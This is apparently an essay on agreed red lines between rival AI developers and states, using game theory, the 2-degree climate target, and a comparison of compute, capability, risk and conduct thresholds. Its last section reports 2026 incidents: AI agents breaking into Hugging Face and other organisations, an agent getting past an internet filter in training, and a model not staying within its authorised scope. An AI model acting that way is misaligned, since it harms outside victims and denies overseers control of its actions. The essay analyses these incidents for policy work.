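A focal point helps people choose among equilibria, but it can't make a choice stable if each person would gain by abandoning it. Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) illustrates how a focal point helps, using a game in which two people can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is aggressive, that person gets 40 and the other gets nothing. Both outcomes in which they behave alike are equilibria, and being friendly is the better choice for anyone who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be friendly. A custom, a leader or a written rule can give people that confidence.

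If being aggressive to a friendly person yields 60 instead of 40, each person does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, and the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma. Persuading each of them that the other will be friendly no longer helps, because being aggressive to a friendly person yields 10 more than being friendly. Myerson warns that if a leader's plan is not an equilibrium, rational people will undermine it by departing from it.

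An uncertain threshold is a serious problem for the red-lines case because it turned Barrett's coordination game into a prisoners' dilemma. Rivals may agree on a line and still have no reason to stop there.

### Two developers at the lowest possible danger point

An invented example shows when two rival developers would stop. Both have reached the lowest level at which the danger threshold could lie, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the R units above that level. Each unit a developer advances earns it 2 and costs its rival 1 in lost business. If either crosses the threshold, both lose 100 but keep what they have earned. Each decides in advance how far to go.

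If the rival holds back, advancing one unit earns 2 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is an expected loss of 100/R. Holding back is therefore at least as good as advancing if

100/R ≥ 2, or R ≤ 50

This is Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line with different numbers. If the rival instead races to the end of the range, catastrophe is certain, so a developer that holds back gives up its earnings without preventing it.

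The table gives one developer's payoff, where racing means advancing to the end of the range.

| Width of range | Both hold back | It races, rival holds back | It holds back, rival races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | −20 | −140 | −60 | Coordination game |
| 80 | 0 | 60 | −180 | −20 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 120 | 0 | 140 | −220 | 20 | Both prefer to race |

Game theorists call the game in the last row Deadlock. Neither developer would want an agreed line in that game, although people outside the race might. The game becomes a prisoners' dilemma only because part of each developer's gain comes at its rival's expense. If advancing took nothing from the rival, two developers would both gain by racing whenever the range was wider than 50.

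Whether rivals are in Deadlock can depend on how large they think the risk is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players earn 2 each per round if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development. But unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent, two players who always choose unsafe development do worse over the whole game than two who always choose safe development.

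### What a line can add

When the range is 40 units wide, both developers would like to hold back, but each needs to be at least 80 percent sure that the other will. With a range of 10 units, 20 percent would be enough. Any common stopping point, including the start, is an equilibrium. If the rival is going to advance 10 units and stop, for example, the best reply is to advance 10 units too, since the rival's advance already exposes both to that risk. But each unit that both advance leaves each of them 1.5 worse off. With an agreed line at the bottom of the range, both would know which stopping point to expect.

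Faster safety research may not remove the need for an agreed line. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing company does, so companies may still need an agreement to coordinate their expectations.

When the range is 80 units wide, expectations alone won't keep developers behind the agreed line, because a developer gains 60 by racing while its rival holds back. Crossing the line then has to trigger a response that takes away more than that gain. If the rival can see the breach in time and race as well, the cheat's gain of 60 becomes a loss of 20, and the threat of this response can sustain restraint in a continuing race. Sanctions worth more than 60 would also be enough.

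Without an agreed line, it is hard to say which step deserves a response. A developer that plans to advance 20 units, one at a time, expects to gain 15 and creates a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Yet each step raises the risk by little more than one percentage point. Once a line is agreed, even the first step past it is a breach. Schelling thought that enemies in war respected limits partly because, if they broke one, they might not find another in time.

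He also saw why a government might refuse to discuss limits. If an adversary fears that any fight could become unlimited, it may avoid starting one. A state that threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI projects might keep its limits vague for the same reason, but this would leave its rivals unsure what will provoke an attack.

Developers' beliefs about the danger can determine whether they face a prisoners' dilemma or a coordination game. Suppose each developer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that a threshold exists. The expected loss from advancing one unit is then 50/R instead of 100/R, and holding back is worthwhile only if the range, R, is no more than 25 units wide. With a range of 40, they would be in a prisoners' dilemma. If joint research or a statement by scientists from both countries convinced them that the chance was 90 percent, the limit would rise to 45 units and they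 would be back in a coordination game.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a persuasive warning could move states from Preemption, where an agreement to pause would not be stable, to Trust, where it could be.

A badly placed line can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developers think there is a 50 percent chance that a threshold lies within 40 units. If one of them then passes a line at 10 units without harm, they should lower that estimate to 43 percent. Someone who had taken the line as a forecast of disaster might lower it much further. Experts who propose a line as a precaution would do better to say so than to present it as the point where the danger begins.

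### The 2-degree climate target

In climate policy, governments have agreed on a line without knowing the threshold. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, they recognized "the scientific view" that global warming should stay below 2 °C. But Hurlstone, White and Newell point out in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that there is no scientific consensus that 2 °C is the threshold for danger.

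*Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the two-degree warming target to the economist William Nordhaus. In the 1970s, he suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting the standard "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten proposing the limit. The European Union adopted the target in 1996, and the G8 group of large economies endorsed it in 2009.

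Jaeger and Jaeger consider whether the 2 °C warming target marks the edge of a catastrophe or the best balance of costs and benefits, and find that neither view justifies 2 °C in particular. Simulations of a major Atlantic current suggested that it would survive warming of up to 2.5 °C, while evidence about sea levels pointed to a limit well below 2 °C. Nordhaus's later cost-benefit analysis put the best level of warming at about 3.5 °C. Jaeger and Jaeger conclude that the target is best understood as a focal point, like a speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour. A round number that applies to everyone is easy to remember, and authorities can change it as they learn more, even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51.

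The 2 °C target is strong evidence that governments can agree on a line when the science doesn't settle where it should be, but much weaker evidence that they will stay behind it. Jaeger and Jaeger themselves expected the world to exceed 2 °C this century, since avoiding this would have required industrialized countries to cut their emissions by about 80 percent by 2030. They argue that this doesn't make the target useless, just as speeding doesn't make speed limits useless. But a speed limit tells each driver what to do, and police fine drivers who break it. The target doesn't tell any country how much to cut, as the Jaegers acknowledge, and nobody punishes a country that cuts too little.

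The line also moved. A year after Copenhagen, governments were discussing 1.5 °C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement mentions both 1.5 °C and 2 °C. Unlike Schelling's negotiator, who lost credibility by giving ground, governments made their target stricter. Even so, a country can now say it supports the goal without saying which number it means.

*Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014) argues that countries coordinate better with several goals, and with indicators based on what governments and companies can deliver, than with a single temperature limit. Jaeger and Jaeger think a single temperature is a better focal point than a combination of indicators. Both claims can be true, because a number that draws attention to a danger may be a poor guide to what any one country should do. AI has the same difficulty. "Do not lose control" is easy to agree on but doesn't tell a developer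 when to stop, while a limit on the size of a training run does.

### Adding a threshold in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun climate diplomacy without the 2-degree target to see what difference it made, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, made a related comparison in the laboratory. They had ten new groups of ten students play their poker-chip game with no threshold, and compared them with the groups from their 2012 study that faced a known or an uncertain threshold. In the new groups, each chip contributed still paid €0.05 to everyone in the group, but there was no catastrophe to avoid.

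| | No threshold | Threshold between 100 and 200 | Threshold of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total that would be best for the group | 100 chips | 200 chips | 150 chips |
| Players who proposed that total | 63% | 29% | 83% |
| Average total the group gave | 49 chips | 77 chips | 151 chips |
| Lowest and highest group totals | 22 and 75 | 55 and 107 | 136 and 159 |

Selfish players should give nothing in the first two games, yet groups with an uncertain threshold gave 57 percent more than groups with no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg infer that talk of "dangerous" climate change has probably led countries to cut emissions a little more than they otherwise would have. This comparison suggests the opposite of Climate Central's report on Barrett's research, which said that naming a red line may hinder action. However, the extra chips did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

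The students with an uncertain threshold may have given more because they had more to gain, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning itself made the difference. They really could lose €15 each, and full cooperation was worth €14 to each of them, compared with €4 for those without a threshold. A government that doubted the danger would not feel the same pressure from a red line.

The groups without a threshold are the better test of a focal point. Almost two-thirds of players proposed the same target of 100 chips, which would have cost each player only €1 to reach. But the groups gave about half the target, only a third of players gave as much as they had pledged, and pledges did not correlate with contributions. Each cheap chip cost its buyer 10 cents and paid back 5, so even a player who expected everyone else to reach the target did better by giving nothing. As Myerson's argument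 predicts, agreeing on a target did not make it an equilibrium.

Players made only one decision and could not punish each other, so the experiment doesn't test a line whose crossing triggers retaliation, which is the kind Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators need. They advise governments to put less effort into agreeing on a collective target than into enforcement, which the Kyoto Protocol on emissions lacked. The United States never joined it, and Canada had no incentive to comply or stay. Barrett has also suggested a series of smaller agreements on individual greenhouse gases, according to Climate Central. For AI, that could mean separate agreements on biological weapons and self-replication, each with its own penalty, so that a dispute over one line would not bring down the others.

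## What a shared limit should measure

Even a separate agreement on each danger would need a line that both sides recognize. Governments and companies have based lines on training compute, what tests show a model can do, the estimated risk of harm, and conduct, meaning what people and AI systems do. To hold between rivals, a line has to stand out, and each side must be able to check whether the other has crossed it. It should also track the danger and keep its meaning as AI improves.

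| Measure | Stands out | A rival can check it | Tracks the danger | Keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a round number | Partly, with inspectors at data centers | Loosely | No, because methods improve |
| Tested capability | Only if everyone uses one definition | Only with access to the model | Fairly well | Yes, if the comparison point is fixed |
| Estimated risk | Yes, as a percentage | Hardly, because estimates rest on judgment | Best, if the estimates are right | Yes |
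| Conduct | Yes, when a breach is a visible event | Sometimes, when there is an outside victim | Late | Mostly |

### Training compute

Two laws in force use compute thresholds, and neither bans training above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category.

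California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times higher. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

President Biden had used 10²⁶ in a 2023 order, which Trump revoked in 2025. California kept the number, which suggests that it works as a focal point. But Europe chose a different power of ten, so roundness alone doesn't determine which number rivals will expect.

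Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The advantage of compute is that developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins.

Training compute also becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later (10²⁶ ÷ 3²). A developer could then match a model covered by California's law with far less compute than that law's threshold and only slightly more than Europe's.

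Estimates of this rate from 2025 differ widely. The MIRI treaty's drafters used the threefold figure, which comes from data on models up to 2023. Aaron Scher, one of those drafters, later compared models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and got 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how he averaged the results. His figures are higher partly because they include improvements made after a model's main training. He warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. The table also includes the rate that Chan and colleagues use, a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months.

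| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years for what once took 10²⁶ | Months until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 6 times (doubling every 4.5 months) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 |

Actual models show the same trend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. DeepSeek-R1, which is better at mathematics and programming, took about a fifth as much and falls below Europe's threshold.

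Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but unmonitored hardware would soon be able to reach it. Suppose a treaty starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and divides its limit by three each year. After four years the limit is 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could reach in about nine days. The limit would also be wrong if lawmakers chose the wrong rate. If they assumed threefold annual gains and the truth was sixfold, it would be four times too loose after two years.

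Compute is the easiest item on the list for a rival to check, because chips and data centers are physical objects. Gan notes that inspectors can detect computing power and tell training from serving customers, but would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. A rule that limits only capability research would therefore leave more room for cheating than one that limits all large training runs.

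### What a model can do

Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly, because they describe what someone could do with a model however its developer built it. But companies define them differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for new ones.

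| Level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with basic relevant technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no one | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological agent with no human involved |
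| Anthropic CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately funded teams with expert help | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it, with damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

High and CB-1 seem similar, but a model that helped a novice grow a known pathogen and was useless for spreading it could be High without reaching CB-1. The upper levels differ more. A model connected to laboratory equipment that could make a known, regulated agent by itself would be Critical, but it need not reach CB-2, because the damage might be no worse than in past epidemics. Conversely, a model could give a well-funded team significant help with a new pathogen without meeting OpenAI's test, which requires that the model enable an expert to develop one. An agreement requiring each company to stop at its own upper level would therefore have them stop at different points.

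OpenAI also uses the levels High and Critical for hacking and for AI that improves itself. In hacking, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. So the same label covers abilities in different areas that may arrive years apart.

OpenAI's definition measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and that fixed baseline is worth copying. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, every small improvement would look safe, even though six successive improvements of 20 percent would roughly triple models' ability.

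### A line that nobody outside can see

The US government has its own capability threshold but keeps it secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

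A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create a mandatory license.

According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review. David Sacks called the change from that draft a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying new models. That makes the threshold easy to accept, but reaching it need not slow anyone down. Sacks also said the framework was only for models that are a "meaningful step-change" in cyber ability, not new versions of existing ones. If officials apply it that way, a developer that improves its models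 in small steps may never be covered.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Five weeks later, the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The law and policy site Just Security objected that the NSA could use a secret procedure to designate any emerging model, and that the government and the developer might then restrict it to trusted partners indefinitely.

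A classified hacking test can help one government decide which models to examine, but it can't be a focal point between two governments. China can't aim to stay below a limit it doesn't know, and it can't tell whether an American company has exceeded it. A government still has good reasons to classify its test, since developers could train their models to pass a published one and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government.

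### How much risk is too much

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm may be, given how severe it is. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

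Koessler and colleagues made the first extended case for applying risk thresholds to frontier AI. A company that decides in advance how much risk is too much has less room to talk itself into accepting more once a profitable model is ready. It can spend its safety budget where it reduces the most risk, and it isn't committed to safety measures chosen before anyone knew what would work. The public can also have a say, through regulators, in what level of risk is acceptable, which is harder when the limit is a test score.

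The main argument against limits on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an AI model helps someone start a pandemic, and that 20 people try each year. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000. To confirm this directly, researchers would have to watch about 60,000 people try with the model's help and see none succeed. In practice, they would break the attack into steps and estimate the chance of success at each one. If an attack had five steps and they underestimated each chance by a factor of two, their estimate for the whole attack would be 32 times too low.

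Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. That incentive would be stronger between rival states, where the estimate determines who has to slow down. They add that AI has many beneficial uses, so someone must decide how much danger the benefits justify. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

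European rules have since taken much the same approach. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define tiers of systemic risk by what models can do, and lets them add risk estimates.

Later work suggests that better calculations alone won't remove the obstacle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each stage of conventional risk management but doesn't propose solutions. Conventional practice begins by defining a system's purpose, where people will use it and which outcomes are acceptable. Most AI standards follow this pattern because their writers had narrow systems in mind. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Aviation engineers can count flight hours, but no comparable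 unit covers everything that millions of people might do with a chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues also call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and say that some new safety practices at AI companies may undermine established ones.

The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026, as an example, that government could cap the existential risk from each frontier company at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. That comes to about 11 percent a year for each company, more than 1,000 times the yearly risk that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable, and the British figure is for the death of one person, not everyone. With three companies at the cap, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months would be about 42 percent. The proposal makes sense only as an improvement on the 75 percent that the same forecasters expect from a full-speed race. People who think the race carries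 a much smaller risk would not see such a cap as a limit.

### Limiting the danger or the delay

A risk ceiling also does not specify how long developers will have to wait. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a development deadline, a limit on how late any new level of capability may arrive. Governments want the deadline because a rival could overtake them if the delay is too long.

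Gan's answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and a rival needs another 12 to catch up, so the regulator has 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If a lab spends all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, the work takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

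Even above that level, someone has to find a schedule that works. In Gan's best one, the lab does only safety research for a year and then resumes development. It works only if productivity is at least 69 percent of what he assumes. Customers would get nothing until development ended, so they would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. At the productivity he assumes, the schedule with the smallest loss would reduce that value by 4.1 percent.

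Rules that fix how labs divide their computing power, by contrast, set the dates in advance and leave the danger uncertain.

| If safety research is | Delay under the risk ceiling | Delay under fixed compute shares |
|---|---|---|
| As productive as Gan assumes | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half as productive | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter as productive | 52 months | 12 months |

The fixed shares in the table give 25 percent of compute to safety, 7.7 percent to capability research, and the rest to customers. At full speed, capability research would get 50 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models.

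The fixed dates have an advantage for two rivals that Gan's model of a single lab leaves out. Under a common ceiling, a country with better safety research could resume much sooner than its rival. The rival would see its opponent moving ahead and would have to trust the assessors that the danger was low. A common limit on compute would stop both for the same time, and each could see when the other restarted. But the pause might be too long or too short.

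A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also allow a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. His own schedules do much better because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time. When he retuned the rules for ten versions of how safety research might work, the ceiling lowered the chance of catastrophe by as much as 74 percentage points in some versions and raised it by as much as 24 in others. It can raise the chance because it delays development late, when the models are most dangerous. The fixed shares lowered the chance in every version, by 15 to 71 points. If the productivity of safety research stays unknown, that is a fairly strong argument for fixed shares, even though they are the cruder rule.

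### What people and models do

A limit can also forbid an act, such as an AI system breaking into computers without permission. People can usually tell whether a break-in happened without agreeing on how capable the model was, and the victim can report it without access to the developer's computers. A rival may therefore learn of a violation even if the developer wants to hide it. Acts that stay inside one company, such as a model copying itself to another of the company's machines, are much easier to hide.

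The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains something close to a conduct line. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document under which six companies will adopt controls to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors and announce a process for these controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But a company's model could still break into someone's network even if the company has the controls it promised. The accord attaches no consequence to such a break-in, so rivals have no agreed point at which to respond.

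The June executive order instead tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. It doesn't mention a model that does so without instructions.

A conduct line reveals danger late. A break-in shows that a model has the ability and will use it, but by then the model already exists. For the worst outcomes, the first breach could be the catastrophe, so a conduct line is most useful for lesser acts that come earlier, such as tampering with logs. What counts as a breach can also change, because it depends largely on what a developer has authorized. If companies give their agents permission to use more and more systems, the same act may stop being a breach.

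### Using more than one

An agreement can use these measures for different purposes. It can use compute to select which models inspectors examine, capability tests to determine which safeguards those models need, and a forbidden act to determine when development must stop. Selecting a harmless model for inspection then does fairly little damage. Above Europe's 10²⁵ line, the developer of such a model has to complete tests and paperwork, whereas a ban at the same level would prevent anyone from building it. This makes it easier to set a low compute threshold, so that fewer dangerous models fall below it.

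Someone still has to keep the filter up to date. The European Commission can change its number to reflect better algorithms, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year. No one has that authority over both the United States and China, so it matters what happens when they can't agree on a revision. If the treaty sets a fixed compute limit, the limit gets looser with each year of deadlock as algorithms improve. If it instead lowers the limit each year unless both governments agree otherwise, deadlock makes the limit tighter, and the side that wants to build more has a reason to return to the talks.

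## What developers and governments did when limits were reached

No government has accepted a limit that tightens automatically, but AI companies have set their own limits, and in 2026 their models began to reach them. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far of whether they keep to the limits they announce. They sometimes stopped, but mostly for weeks at a time, and more often because a model had misbehaved than because it had become too capable.

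### A pledge that its author rewrote

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training whenever its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

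The change is easy to defend if rivals will race anyway. A company that stops alone gives up its profits, and the world is hardly safer if someone else builds the same model a few months later. But the new condition is odd for a company that hopes others will slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to keep pacing after the follower has caught up. A leader following Anthropic's rule would stop pacing at that point, because its lead would be gone.

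If every developer adopted the same rule, it would not slow a close race. Suppose a "significant" lead meant six months and three companies were within three months of one another. None would pause, even if all three thought the next model had a one in four chance of causing a disaster.

The episode is strong evidence that a company can withdraw a limit it set for itself when the limit becomes inconvenient. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if it had a dangerous model. No pledge required the company to slow down later that year, but Amodei said in November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

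A six-week delay puts a developer at a small but not trivial disadvantage. If software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, the rate that Chan and colleagues use, a rival that kept working would become about 24 percent more efficient in six weeks and 2.5 times as efficient in six months. A company's willingness to accept a six-week delay is little evidence that it would accept a six-month one. And because Anthropic chose the delay at its own discretion, its rivals can't tell what would make it delay again.

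### A limit that changed the release

OpenAI kept its threshold and reached it. In February 2026, it treated a model as "High" in hacking ability for the first time, as a precaution. Seven months later, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations and then to paying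 ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

The threshold changed how OpenAI handled Astra internally and what it sold, but OpenAI still released the model and had already planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Whether OpenAI followed the framework depends on whether the safeguards met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

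Limits on access are a sensible way to keep customers from using the model to attack someone. They help less against thieves who copy the model, and not at all against what the model does before release, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing the level, since a company trying to avoid scrutiny could have decided that the evidence fell just short. But customers and investors also learn from a "Critical" rating that a model is extremely powerful, so the announcement was not purely a sacrifice. A harder test would be a Critical model that OpenAI could not sell in any form without breaking its own rules.

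The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so. Like Anthropic's condition about its lead, this clause protects the company from being the only careful developer. If all developers had such a clause, the least careful one could allow all the others to relax their requirements by releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

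### Pauses after models misbehaved

The clearest interruptions of 2026 came after AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. Several of these interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task.

| What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
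| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| An OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools |
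| GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests | OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October |

OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both accounts are self-reported, though a company has little to gain by inventing a pause that would delay its products.

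These are the best cases of a limit that changed behaviour, although neither company had defined that limit as sharply as its capability levels. Nobody had to estimate how dangerous the models were, because the models had already done something that their developers, and in the July cases outside victims, could recognise as wrong. This fits the view that people can agree on an unacceptable act more easily than on an unacceptable level of ability.

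The cases also have the weakness of that kind of line, since developers reacted to break-ins after they had happened. The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of internal tests before the public had the model, giving up a release and not just some weeks of training (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Commercial interest could explain that decision just as well as caution. A model that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product, and customers who gave it access to their systems might sue. The decision therefore gives some support to David Sacks's argument that the market already punishes careless developers. But it is no evidence that the market would do so in the harder case, where a model serves its customers well but endangers everyone else.

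OpenAI ended its August pause by restarting its largest run on 28 August, six days before it began releasing Astra. Less than a month later, another agent got around its controls. This suggests that a company under pressure to resume is a poor judge of when it's safe to do so. It doesn't prove that the restart was premature, because the new safeguards may have stopped several other failures. OpenAI again set its own condition for ending the September pause, saying that it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

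Press reports gave different causes for OpenAI's September pause in training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to the agent that questioned a chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) tied it to earlier incidents involving American government websites. A rival that wanted to follow OpenAI's example would have had to guess which kind of event called for a pause.

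### Promises made together

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he proposed three steps:

- Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them.
- The industry would coordinate on how fast to advance.
- Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg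 Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The others matched the step of letting evaluators in, but not that of agreeing on a pace. Letting evaluators in means giving up some secrecy, but it does not slow a company down, and it has some benefit even if rivals refuse. Agreeing on a pace means giving up a lead, works only if the others comply, and may break American antitrust law. Altman's promise therefore shows that one company's commitment can prompt another's when the commitment requires little sacrifice. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to anything.

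Zuckerberg's answer is reasonable for the narrower question of whether companies delay unsafe products on their own. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so in 2026, but each delayed when it was worried about its own model. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, companies keep racing in cases where both would earn more by slowing down together.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court could enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord sets no point at which a signatory must stop, so even perfect compliance would not show that rivals can keep to a limit together.

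Three days before the signing, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." To a country that already expects to win, a limit on both sides is mostly a loss. That reasoning depends on the size of the lead. In May, McGuire had estimated it at eight months, and if he was nearer the truth, Trump was turning down limits from a weaker position than he thought.

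### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

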